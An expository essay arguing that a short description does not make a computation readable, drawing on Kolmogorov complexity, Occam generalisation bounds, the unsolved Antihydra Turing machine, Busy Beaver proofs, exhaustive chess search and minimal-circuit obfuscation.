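# Why a short description does not make a computation readable

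## Description length and what it means to read a computation

The description length of a program, a circuit or a trained neural network is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a code fixed in advance. Computer scientists have used measures of this kind since the 1960s to make the idea of simplicity exact. Something with a short description is often easy to understand, but it can also have a very short description and do something that no one who tries can work out. The reasons differ from case to case, and comparing the cases requires definitions of shortness and reading. Shortness has a standard definition, but reading has to be defined more carefully.

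### Kolmogorov complexity

Most things have many descriptions, and some of them waste bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, with the symbol K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced it independently between 1964 and 1966, as Bédard recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). A million zeros have a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have one close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. (The choice of machine, or of programming language, shifts all these figures by at most a constant.)

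Most strings, like most sequences of coin flips, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n−c bits, and each outputs at most one string. So of the 2^n strings of n bits, fewer than one in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

The conditional form, K(x|y), measures the description length of x when y is already known. Milovanov's *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) defines it using an interpreter, a program that takes another program as data and runs it. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that makes the interpreter output x when y is the input. Grünwald and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), describe this as getting y "for free". K(x|y) can be read as the length of x for a reader who already knows y. For example,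 the new edition of a dictionary has a shorter description for someone who owns the previous edition, because they need only the corrections. Knowing more never lengthens the description by more than a constant, since a program can ignore its input. Unlike an ordinary reader, though, this one has unlimited time and only has to reproduce x.

No general method can find the shortest program. Bédard's proof is a version of Berry's paradox, in which a short phrase seems to pick out the smallest number too complicated for any short phrase. Suppose a machine could compute K(x) for every x. Then a program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program has to contain the machinery for computing K, which has some fixed size, and the number one million, which takes about forty bits. If the machinery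 fits into 50,000 bits, a program of little more than 50,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs over a million. If the machinery is bigger, a bigger threshold produces the same contradiction, because the threshold grows far faster than the number of bits needed to state it. So no machine can compute K(x) for every x. Any program for x gives an upper limit on K(x), but in general nobody can rule out a shorter one. In practice people count the bits of the best description they have found.

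### Why shortness looks like a route to understanding

The obvious argument for shortness is that there is less to read. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, gave a fuller version of it. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and the people who teach that code understand it. Training then produces millions of weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. All the weights are open to inspection, and yet nobody can say how they tell a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording put the difference down to compressibility. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although the game can run in 255,168 different ways. For Go nobody knows a compact set of rules, and any small number of them leaves a great deal of the game unexplained. They concluded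 that compactness has, so far, been necessary for what they would call meaningful understanding, while allowing that people or other intelligent beings might one day find ways to reason about systems that are not compact. (Some researchers hold the stronger view that to understand a thing simply is to compress it.)

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) set out to prove that no AI system that performs well in a complicated environment can have an explanation that is both completely faithful and interpretable. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "interpretable", so they substituted shortness, which they describe as "not sufficient, but necessary" because people can read and remember only so much text. A necessary condition can only rule explanations out, and they deliberately used it that way. Their inequality adds the length of a completely faithful explanation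 to the logarithm of the system's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts. The sum cannot fall much below the average Kolmogorov complexity of the right output given the input. Where that complexity is high, any completely faithful explanation of a system that predicts well must be long, and therefore not interpretable.

If the explanation had been short, that would not have shown that anyone could read it. The same caution applies to *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), which uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how complex an explanation is. A high value is a reason to doubt that people will follow the explanation, but a low value gives little reason to think they will.

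Lillicrap and Kording had some evidence that a compact description is not enough to make a network understandable. Engineers had compressed networks for ImageNet, a standard test in classifying photographs, to around 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people still could not understand them in any meaningful sense. This evidence is rather weak because 100,000 numbers is still a lot to read, so a convincing case needs much smaller examples.

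The claim that a short description is necessary also needs qualifying. A telephone directory is long and hardly compressible, yet anyone can look up a number in it within a minute. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a related point about decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions. The whole tree may grow much faster than the path that any one case takes through it. A tree with a million end points, for example, can settle each case in twenty questions. Compactness seems necessary for understanding a whole system at once, but good organisation is enough for answering many particular questions about it.

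### What a length budget guarantees

A length budget is an upper limit on description length and requires nothing else. It gives a guarantee about prediction, though it may not give understanding. The proof of that guarantee is short enough to include in full.

Suppose a learner chooses a classification rule, such as a spam filter, from all the rules that L bits can encode. It chooses by testing them on m examples. A rule's training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the share it would get wrong over everything the same source might produce. The learner may search through so many rules that one of them fits the examples by luck.

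Take first a single rule, fixed before anyone has seen the examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by ε or more. That chance is at most e^(−2mε²). Now there are at most 2^L rules of L bits. The chance that at least one of them misleads by that much is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, 2^L × e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound:

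ε = √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of L bits, including the one the learner chooses, has a true error at most ε above its training error. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the same result for any finite number M of rules, and setting M = 2^L gives the formula above.

For a rule of L = 1,000 bits, m = 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two terms in the numerator are about 693 and 3. Dividing 696 by 200,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.059. With 95 percent confidence, a rule that gets 10 percent of the examples wrong will therefore get no more than about 16 percent wrong in future. A single rule fixed beforehand would have a margin of 0.004, so being free to choose among 2^1,000 rules adds only about 0.055. With the same number of examples, the margin reaches 1 at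 around 288,000 bits, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

The bound also works when the rules differ in length. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) has a version that gives each rule a share of δ that halves with every extra bit. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the shares add up to no more than δ if no codeword is the beginning of another. For rules that make no mistakes on the examples, the margin in this version has no square root, and the figures above give 0.007. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replaces L with K(h|A), the description length of the trained network h given its architecture A, the layout of its parts. Since nobody can compute K(h|A), he uses the size of the stored file as an upper limit. Such bounds give informative guarantees even for networks with billions of weights.

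The first condition is that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the future cases. Seldin's textbook gives the example of a language model trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, which may perform very differently on Twitter. The second condition is that someone fixes the code before seeing the examples. Otherwise the learner could wait to see which rule did best and assign it a one-bit codeword.

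The bound does not require the rules to be readable. Its proof depends only on how many rules of L bits there are, not on what they are like. If the code were shuffled at random, so that neighbouring codewords stood for unrelated rules, the bound would still hold.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this point in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). Suppose we number all possible rules and allow only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than the number of examples. With 100,000 examples there are 9,592 such primes, so fourteen bits are enough to name any permitted rule, and a rule that fits the examples comes with an excellent guarantee. Yet most of these rules are extremely long. If the numbering goes through all program texts in order of length, the rule for m = 7 is about 2.3 million bits long, and the later ones would not fit into any physical memory.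 Shalizi concluded that the guarantee comes entirely from restricting the search, not from the simplicity of the rules. Wilson's file sizes support the same conclusion, because compressing the file more tightly improves the guarantee, but a well-compressed file looks like noise to anybody who opens it.

### Legibility and the three reading questions

A computation is legible, or readable, when a reader with stated knowledge and a stated amount of time can answer a stated set of questions about it without testing every input. Legibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the computation. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), Zhou and Danks similarly hold that a model's interpretability is relative to an audience, and that engineers, users and the people a system affects want different things from it.

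In K(x|y), y can represent what the reader already knows. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for the reader's time, which soon becomes the binding limit for humans. Lipton's strictest notion of a transparent model requires that a person can step through every calculation in "reasonable" time. He granted that the word is subjective, but human limits let it vary by only a few orders of magnitude. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) timed people who worked through models by hand. They took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than thirty minutes for one neural network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds a time limit into description length itself. It takes the best description available to an observer with limited computing time and splits it into a part for structure and a part for what still looks random. This is closer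 to a real reader's situation, but the result is still a number of bits and doesn't measure what the observer can do with the structure.

Hence the stated set of questions. Three of them come up again and again: what does this step do, what will the whole do, and what is this part for? The Luhn check, which catches typing errors in payment card numbers, is a convenient example. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. In the programming language Python, with the digits in a list n, this takes about seventy characters:

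`sum(d*2-9*(d>4) if i%2 else d for i,d in enumerate(reversed(n)))%10==0`

Anybody who knows a little Python can say what a single step of the program does. For example, `d*2-9*(d>4)` doubles a digit and subtracts nine if the digit was more than four, so 7 becomes 5. The same reader can also work through one card number on paper. The literature's term for working through a whole model this way is simulatability. A related term, decomposability, covers models whose parts people can analyse one at a time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses both terms.

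Working through one number gives one answer, but a reader may also need to know how the check behaves on all numbers. For example, can a person mistype a single digit of a valid number and still pass? For sixteen-digit numbers, testing every case would mean about 10^17 checks, which would take more than four years at a billion a second. A reader can work out the answer in a minute. Doubling with the subtraction turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, which are all different, so one wrong digit always changes the total by between one and nine, and the check fails. The definition includes the phrase "without testing every input" because of this difference. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used both kinds of question to measure how readable formulas are. Its survey counted correct answers about a formula's output separately from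 correct answers about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval.

*What is this part for?* Doubling every second digit exposes swaps of neighbouring digits, an easy mistake that would not change a plain sum. It misses only swaps of 0 and 9. Subtracting nine ensures that the check catches a 5 typed for a 0. Without it, a doubled 5 would add ten to the total, which for this check is the same as adding nothing, so the error could go undetected. A reader who did not know that people copy card numbers by hand could carry out the check correctly for years without learning why it subtracts nine.

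## Antihydra, a very short program whose behaviour is unknown

The compressed networks that Lillicrap and Kording cited still had around 100,000 adjustable numbers. Antihydra is a far shorter program, at 56 bits, yet nobody knows whether it ever stops. A member of an online mathematics project, known as mxdys, first reported its erratic behaviour in June 2024.

### The machine and its loop

Antihydra is a Turing machine, the standard minimal model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of six states, A to F. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table, where the entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives the whole table:

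| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, right, B | 1, right, A |
| B | 0, left, C | 1, left, E |
| C | 1, left, D | 1, left, C |
| D | 1, left, A | 0, left, B |
| E | 1, left, F | 1, right, E |
| F | (halt) | 0, right, A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, and it halts if it ever reads a 0 in state F.

Each of the twelve entries is either a halt or one of 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 instructions, so there are 25^12 possible tables. The base-2 logarithm of 25^12 is 55.7, which means that 56 bits are enough to pick out this one. (The count assumes a reader who already knows how to run such a table, just as K(x|y) assumes one who knows y.)

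The machine does arithmetic, although its table doesn't look like arithmetic. After eleven steps there are four 1s in a row on the tape. From then on the tape keeps returning to the same layout: a block of 1s, a single 0, and a longer block of 1s on the right. States A and E move right over a row of 1s without changing it, and state C moves left over a row in the same way. In these sweeps the machine replaces every two 1s in the long block with three in a new block further right, so the long block grows by about half in each round. If the long block's length was even before the round, the left-hand block gains two 1s. If it was odd, the left-hand block loses one, or the machine halts if there is none to lose.

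Let b be the length of the left-hand block and a the length of the long one plus four. The whole behaviour then reduces to a short loop, in which `a // 2` means half of a, rounded down:

```
a, b = 8, 0
while b != -1:
    if a % 2 == 0:
        b = b + 2
    else:
        b = b - 1
    a = a + a // 2
```

The first six rounds are easy to do by hand:

| Round | a | Even or odd | New b | New a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
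| 1 | 8 | even | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 | 90 |

The Turing machine needs 4,841 steps to get this far.

Anyone who has seen the loop can say what each step does and what the states are for, although nobody designed them. The loop is more readable than the table but also longer. Even shortened to 36 characters of Python, it takes 288 bits to store, about five times as many as the table.

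### Why nobody knows whether it halts

The variable b goes up by two for every even number and down by one for every odd number. The loop therefore ends only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Neither formula seems to produce odd numbers more often than even ones, so b should rise by about 0.5 per round on average.

Suppose that even and odd come up like tosses of a fair coin. Let r be the probability that b ever falls one below its present level. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by two and then has to fall three levels, which has probability r³. So r = ½ + ½r³. Because b drifts upwards, r is less than 1, and the solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To reach −1, b has to fall b + 1 levels, which has probability r^(b+1).

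At the start, this gives a 62 percent chance of halting. After six rounds, when b is 9, the chance is 0.8 percent. BusyBeaverWiki reports a simulation of 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, by which point b had passed 2^37. The chance of halting after that has more than 28 billion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The mathematician John Conway coined the word "probviously" for cases like this.

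It still isn't a proof, because nothing in the loop is random. The coin-flip model is exactly right for a starting number picked at random, because the first t evens and odds depend only on the number's last t binary digits, and each of the 2^t possible patterns comes from exactly one choice of those digits. (For t = 2, the starting numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 give even-even, odd-odd, even-odd and odd-even.) But Antihydra starts only from 8, and a single starting number can behave very differently from the average. If a starts at 1, for instance, it stays at 1 for ever, so every number in the sequence is odd. Nobody has ruled out that 8 is a less obvious exception.

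The Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937, is hard for similar reasons. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The science journalist Brubaker points out in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that solving one problem would not automatically settle the other, though the same techniques might well help with both. Antihydra concerns a single starting number, but that helps only if the sequence ends, because running it can in principle show that it ends but never that it goes on for ever.

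A closer relative of Antihydra in number theory is Mahler's Z-number problem, which has been open for decades. In every round of Antihydra, a is one more than K × (3/2)^n rounded down, where n is the number of rounds so far and K is a constant. Whether the program halts therefore depends on which of these rounded numbers are even. Mahler's problem is much the same kind of question about multiples of powers of 3/2.

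Antihydra was still unsolved at the end of October 2026. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, it was one of 608 six-state machines that mxdys had not yet decided, counting equivalent machines once. Most of the hard ones have a probable answer, but one of them has an estimated 60% chance of running forever and a 40% chance of halting, so we can't even guess its behaviour with much confidence.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

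In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own text, then loops forever if the method predicts a halt and halts if it predicts a loop, so the method would be wrong about that program.

This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but any particular program may still be solvable. Antihydra is unsolved because nobody has found the mathematics to settle it, and somebody might yet do so. Some longer machines present a harder problem. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists one with 215 states, whose table takes about 4,200 bits, that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms cannot prove that it runs for ever unless they are contradictory.

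In 1953, Henry Rice extended Turing's result about halting to other questions about what a program computes. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide whether a program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, given any machine M, we can write a program that first runs M on a blank tape and, if M halts, applies the Luhn check to a card number. This program is a working Luhn check if M halts, and otherwise it never answers. A method that could decide whether any given program is a working Luhn check would therefore solve the halting problem.

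When M is Antihydra, the resulting program is a few hundred characters long and every line is clear, but nobody knows for certain whether it checks card numbers or does nothing.

### The five-state record holder

Short machines that do halt can be just as baffling to watch. The best-known ones come from the Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 to give simple examples of functions that no program can compute. One of these functions, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine of this kind makes before halting, starting from a blank tape. A program that computed S(n) for every n could be used to solve the halting problem, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can compute S, and people have to work out its values one by one. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

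For five states, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Its table takes 44 bits. They established that it halts by running it, with some tricks to speed things up, and a person who watches the head go back and forth 47 million times will learn little else. In 1993 Pascal Michel proved that the machine carries out this procedure:

1. Start with x = 0.
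2. If x is divisible by 3, replace it with (5x + 18)/3.
3. If x leaves a remainder of 1, replace it with (5x + 22)/3.
4. If it leaves a remainder of 2, halt. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The values of x are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1584, 2646, 4416, 7366 and 12284. The last one leaves a remainder of 2, so the procedure ends at the fifteenth check. A reader can confirm with a pencil in a few minutes that the machine halts, and a formula for the number of steps in each round gives the exact total. The machine and its table are the same as before, but the new description turns unreadable behaviour into school arithmetic.

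The procedure also shows how far to trust arguments from chance. If remainders came up at random, the odds against getting through fourteen checks without a halt would be about 290 to 1. The machine does it anyway. (This is less of a coincidence than it looks, because Marxen and Buntrock were searching a huge number of machines for the one that ran longest.)

A machine is not guaranteed to have such a description. Brubaker notes that some researchers had expected the record holders to be "spaghetti code" with no high-level account, but that the best-known five- and six-state machines have so far turned out otherwise. Even a good description doesn't always show whether a machine halts. Michel's procedure does, because it soon ends. Antihydra's loop is just as simple, but it turns a question about a tape into an open problem about numbers.

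### Deciding 181 million machines

Marxen and Buntrock's machine gave a lower bound for S(5). Showing that this bound was the true value required a proof that every other five-state machine either halts sooner or never halts. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, did so.

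There are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, five-state tables. Most of them differ only in entries that the machine never reaches or in the names of the states. The collaborators therefore started with an empty table, and each time a run reached a missing entry, they tried every way to fill it, leaving out renamings. This cut the number of machines to 181,385,789.

Each of these went through a series of deciders, programs that try to determine whether a machine halts. If a machine halts, running it long enough will show that. To show that a machine never halts, nearly all the deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that no step can leave. A machine that starts in such a set stays in it, so it never halts. The simplest example is a machine whose first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in state A. On a blank tape it reads another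 0 at every step, so the set contains only "state A on a blank tape".

The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

The collaborators wrote the final proof in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal argument). They programmed the enumeration and the deciders in Coq, proved them correct, and ran them there. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121 lines that state the theorem and its definitions. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records a second version of the proof in Lean, another proof assistant. Marcelo Fornet began this version with the help of Claude AI, and it was complete by 25 July 2026.

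The halting question now has a certified answer for every five-state machine. For the great majority of these machines, nobody had to understand how the machine works, because a closed set can show that a machine never halts and still not show what it is doing. For six states, the same reduction leaves about 33 billion tables, including Antihydra's. Blanchard and colleagues, deliberately echoing Brady, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

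### Perfect chess by exhaustive search

A program can be short, clear and certain to end, and still give a reader no clue to what it will do, so the difficulty is not limited to programs that might run for ever. A program that plays perfect chess is the classic example.

A chess position's value is the result if the game is over. Otherwise, it is the best value, for the player whose turn it is, among the positions that one legal move can lead to. The rules limit the number of moves without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends, and so would a search that calculates values this way. Written out with the rules of chess, the search is a program of a page or two that would never lose from a position where it could force at least a draw. No computer could finish running it, because there are 20 ways to play the first move, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first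 three, counting each player's turn as one move, and the number keeps growing at a similar rate.

Suppose someone ran the program anyway, and it moved a knight to the edge of the board. A player who asked why would learn only that no other move had a higher value. The program contains no concept of a weak king or a trapped bishop, so the whole justification for the move is the tree of continuations below it. If a simple rule settled ties, the table of best moves for all positions would have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because this short program prints it, but neither the program nor the table contains the reasons a chess player would want.

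Something close to this already exists for chess endgames. Computer scientists have worked backwards from checkmate through every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the forced wins they found last more than 500 moves. Their tables list the outcome and the best moves for each position, but not the purpose of any move.

### Adding a limit on running time

Computer scientists have two well-known ways of bringing time into description length. Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in 1988. To find the depth of a string, take all the programs that print it and are at most s bits longer than the shortest one, for some chosen margin s. The depth is the running time of the fastest of them. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million coin flips, which a program can simply copy out. The table of perfect chess moves seems to be deep, since the only short program anyone knows for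 it is the endless-looking search. (Nobody has proved that there is no quick one.)

Logical depth measures how much work went into an object, but not how well a reader can follow it. The coin flips, for example, are as shallow as the zeros, although they contain nothing to understand.

Leonid Levin's measure Kt, from 1973, puts length and time into one sum. For each program p that prints x, add its length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. The smallest total is Kt(x):

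Kt(x) = min over p of (length of p + log₂(steps of p))

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt(x) is computable. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a computer can run every program of length L up to k for 2^(k−L) steps. This step limit keeps each stage finite, even when some programs never halt. The first k at which some program prints x is Kt(x), rounded up.

Using Kt to limit which programs count as readable, though, would still allow very long running times, because doubling the running time adds only one bit. For the five-state record holder, the table contributes 44 bits and the 47 million steps contribute about 25.5. If perfect chess took 10^120 steps, in line with Claude Shannon's estimate of the number of possible games, the time would add only about 400 bits, as much as fifty characters of text.

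A fixed ceiling on the number of steps is stricter. Every program gets T steps and fails if it has not finished by then. The halting problem no longer arises, because running a program for T steps settles whether it finishes in time. Rice's theorem no longer applies either. A program can read at most T symbols of its input in T steps, so there are only finitely many cases to test, and a machine can answer any question about the program's behaviour. For any ceiling that present computers can reach, a program that runs Antihydra before the Luhn check fails on every card number.

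A decidable question can still take far too long to answer. Testing the plain Luhn check on every sixteen-digit number would take years, and each extra digit makes it ten times longer. For programs in general, nobody knows a reliably fast way to find out whether at least one input produces a "yes", and most computer scientists believe there is none. A conjecture even proposes a version of Rice's theorem for Boolean circuits, where running time is no obstacle. A version of Turing's argument also applies to computations with a time limit. If some method could always predict, in far fewer than T steps, what a program will answer after T steps, a program could apply the method to itself and give the opposite answer within T steps. So there is no general shortcut even for one input.

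A limit on search depth does help if it is low enough for a person to check every case. In a chess problem with mate in two, White makes a move, Black has perhaps thirty replies, and White has a checkmate against each. A player can go through all of them, and that small tree of moves is then a good reason for the first move. But a search this shallow is no longer enough to play perfect chess.

A limit on the number of rounds lets a reader check every case only if the limit is very low. If Antihydra's loop could start from any number and had to stop after three rounds, there would be eight possible patterns of even and odd, which a reader could list by the last three binary digits of the starting number. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 patterns, and after fifty about 10^15, each produced by some starting number. Small trained networks pose the same difficulty, since the number of cases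 can multiply with each further step.

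## The smallest equivalent circuit as an obfuscator

A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. It has no loops, so it always finishes and the halting problem does not arise. Its size is the number of gates. Every circuit has a smallest equivalent, a circuit with as few gates as possible that gives the same output for every input. An obfuscator is a procedure that rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but hides how it does so. Replacing a circuit with its smallest equivalent meets a standard cryptographic definition of an obfuscator, even though removing everything superfluous looks like a good way to make the circuit easier to read.

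### Two definitions of obfuscation

Software companies have long scrambled their code to stop competitors from copying it, usually without proof that the scrambling works. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked what such a proof would have to show. In all their definitions, the obfuscated circuit O(C) computes the same function as the original circuit C and is at most polynomially larger. For example, a circuit of s gates may grow to s² or s³ gates, but not to 2^s.

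The stricter definition is the virtual black box. Anything that someone can efficiently compute from O(C), they could also efficiently compute by running C on inputs of their choice, without ever seeing the gates. To make this exact, let A be any efficient attacker who receives O(C) and answers a yes-or-no question about it. There must be an efficient simulator S that knows only the size of C and can only run it, but says "yes" (written as 1) almost equally often:

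|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|)

The superscript means that S can run C but not look inside it. The function α must be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on for every power of k as the size k grows.

A virtual black box is the opposite of a legible computation, because testing inputs is all that anyone can usefully do with it.

The weaker definition is indistinguishability obfuscation. It compares two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function, and requires that no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

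|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

This definition limits what O(C) reveals about whether C was C₁ or C₂, but not what it reveals about the function they share.

### Choosing one circuit for each function

Barak and colleagues proved in one sentence that indistinguishability obfuscators exist if their running time is unlimited. For a circuit C, O(C) is the first circuit, in alphabetical order of written descriptions, that has the same size as C and computes the same function.

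The function and the size stay the same, so only indistinguishability needs checking. If C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function, the procedure searches the same list for the same function in both cases and stops at the same circuit. O(C₁) and O(C₂) are therefore identical, and cryptographers call such an obfuscator perfect because the difference between the two probabilities is zero for every attacker, even one with unlimited time.

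Choosing the alphabetically first of the *smallest* equivalent circuits works for the same reason, because the result depends only on the function. In this version, C₁ and C₂ don't need to be the same size. A canonical form is a single representative chosen for all the programs that compute the same function.

Neither procedure is practical. With ten inputs and twenty gates of three kinds, each joining two earlier wires, there are about 10^60 written descriptions to search, and the procedure may have to test each one on all 1,024 input combinations.

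For a small enough function, a person can find the smallest circuit by hand. Suppose two engineers design the lock for a laboratory door. One of them lists the cases in which the door should open:

`(badge AND code) OR (badge AND guard)`

The other lists the reasons for keeping it shut, which are a missing badge, or the lack of both a code and a guard's approval:

`NOT ((NOT badge) OR (NOT (code OR guard)))`

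These circuits have three and five gates, and they open the door in exactly the same cases. The smallest equivalent of both has two gates:

`badge AND (code OR guard)`

One gate could not be enough, because the output depends on three inputs and a gate joins at most two wires.

The smallest circuit is easier to read than either original, but it no longer shows which engineer's design it came from. An inspector could match each written reason for refusal with a gate in the five-gate circuit, where `NOT badge` is its own gate, but the smallest circuit has no such gate. So the smallest circuit can make the overall function easier to see while removing the evidence of what each part was for.

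The same thing happens to everything else in a circuit that doesn't affect its output. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, treat this as one purpose of obfuscation, and give the example of embarrassing comments that a company might want to remove from its code. Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, if one exists, also removes any watermark (a mark hidden in a program to identify its owner or buyer) that leaves the program's function unchanged. Once obfuscated, the marked program is indistinguishable from an unmarked one of the same size.

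### What the smallest circuit gives away

Goldwasser and Rothblum also pointed out a weakness of this obfuscator. It reveals a small circuit for the function, and for some functions, they wrote, this is "a great deal of information to give away".

Logical formulas show why. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. The following one is not:

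`(a OR b) AND (a OR NOT b) AND (NOT a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)`

Each of the four possible choices makes one of the brackets false, so the formula is always false, and its smallest equivalent is the constant 0. This is easy to check with two variables, but with several hundred there are too many choices to try, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Anyone given the smallest equivalent could still tell immediately whether the formula is always false, because the smallest equivalent is the constant 0 exactly when it is.

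The shortest form of an unsatisfiable formula is therefore about as legible as a computation can be, but it is hard to find. A fast method for finding smallest circuits would also be a fast method for satisfiability. Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. That would prove that P = NP, where P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.

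Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that if P equals NP, the smallest equivalent circuit can be found quickly, which would provide an efficient and perfect obfuscator. But it would not hide much from a reader with a computer, because that reader could also quickly find out whether a circuit ever outputs 1, or whether two circuits ever give different outputs for the same input.

### Best-possible obfuscation

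Indistinguishability seems a weak guarantee if the output can still reveal so much. Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition with a clearer meaning, called best-possible obfuscation. Anything someone can efficiently learn from the obfuscated circuit O(C₁), including a secret, they could also efficiently learn from any other circuit C₂ of the same size and function. Formally, for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable.

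For efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to indistinguishability. The proof is short:

- If O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, the simulator can run O on C₂ and then run L on the result. O(C₁) and O(C₂) look alike, so what L gets out of them looks alike too.
- If O is a best-possible obfuscator, take the learner that simply hands over the circuit it receives. Its simulator's output S(C₂) has to resemble both O(C₁) and O(C₂), so these also resemble each other.

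Suppose a program squares numbers modulo a large number N and saves time by using the two secret primes whose product is N. An ordinary program can do the same squaring with N alone. If the two programs are the same size, padded if necessary, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator has to hide the primes. Otherwise anyone could factor N by writing the ordinary program, obfuscating it, and extracting the primes from the result. People believe that factoring large numbers is hard.

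The circuit with the fewest gates offers no such protection. It might well use the primes, in which case someone who knew only N could not produce it in a reasonable time. In general, the argument for equivalence fails for a slow obfuscator because an efficient simulator cannot run it. If replacing a circuit with its smallest equivalent were best-possible obfuscation, some efficient simulator could find the smallest circuit from any other circuit for the same function, and could therefore solve satisfiability.

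Goldwasser and Rothblum found strong evidence that other slow obfuscators cannot close this gap. Suppose that a perfect best-possible obfuscator, however slow, exists for formulas. Let φ be a formula, and let ψ be a formula of the same size that is known to be unsatisfiable. The obfuscator's simulator S is fast and uses random bits. If φ is unsatisfiable, S can produce the same circuits from φ as from ψ, so some random bits r and r′ give S(φ; r) = S(ψ; r′). If φ is satisfiable, the circuits S produces from φ and ψ compute different functions, so they are never the same. The pair r and r′ would therefore be a short, quickly checkable proof that φ is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a proof. The full theorem also covers obfuscators whose outputs differ slightly in distribution. If these existed, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence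 of problem classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level.

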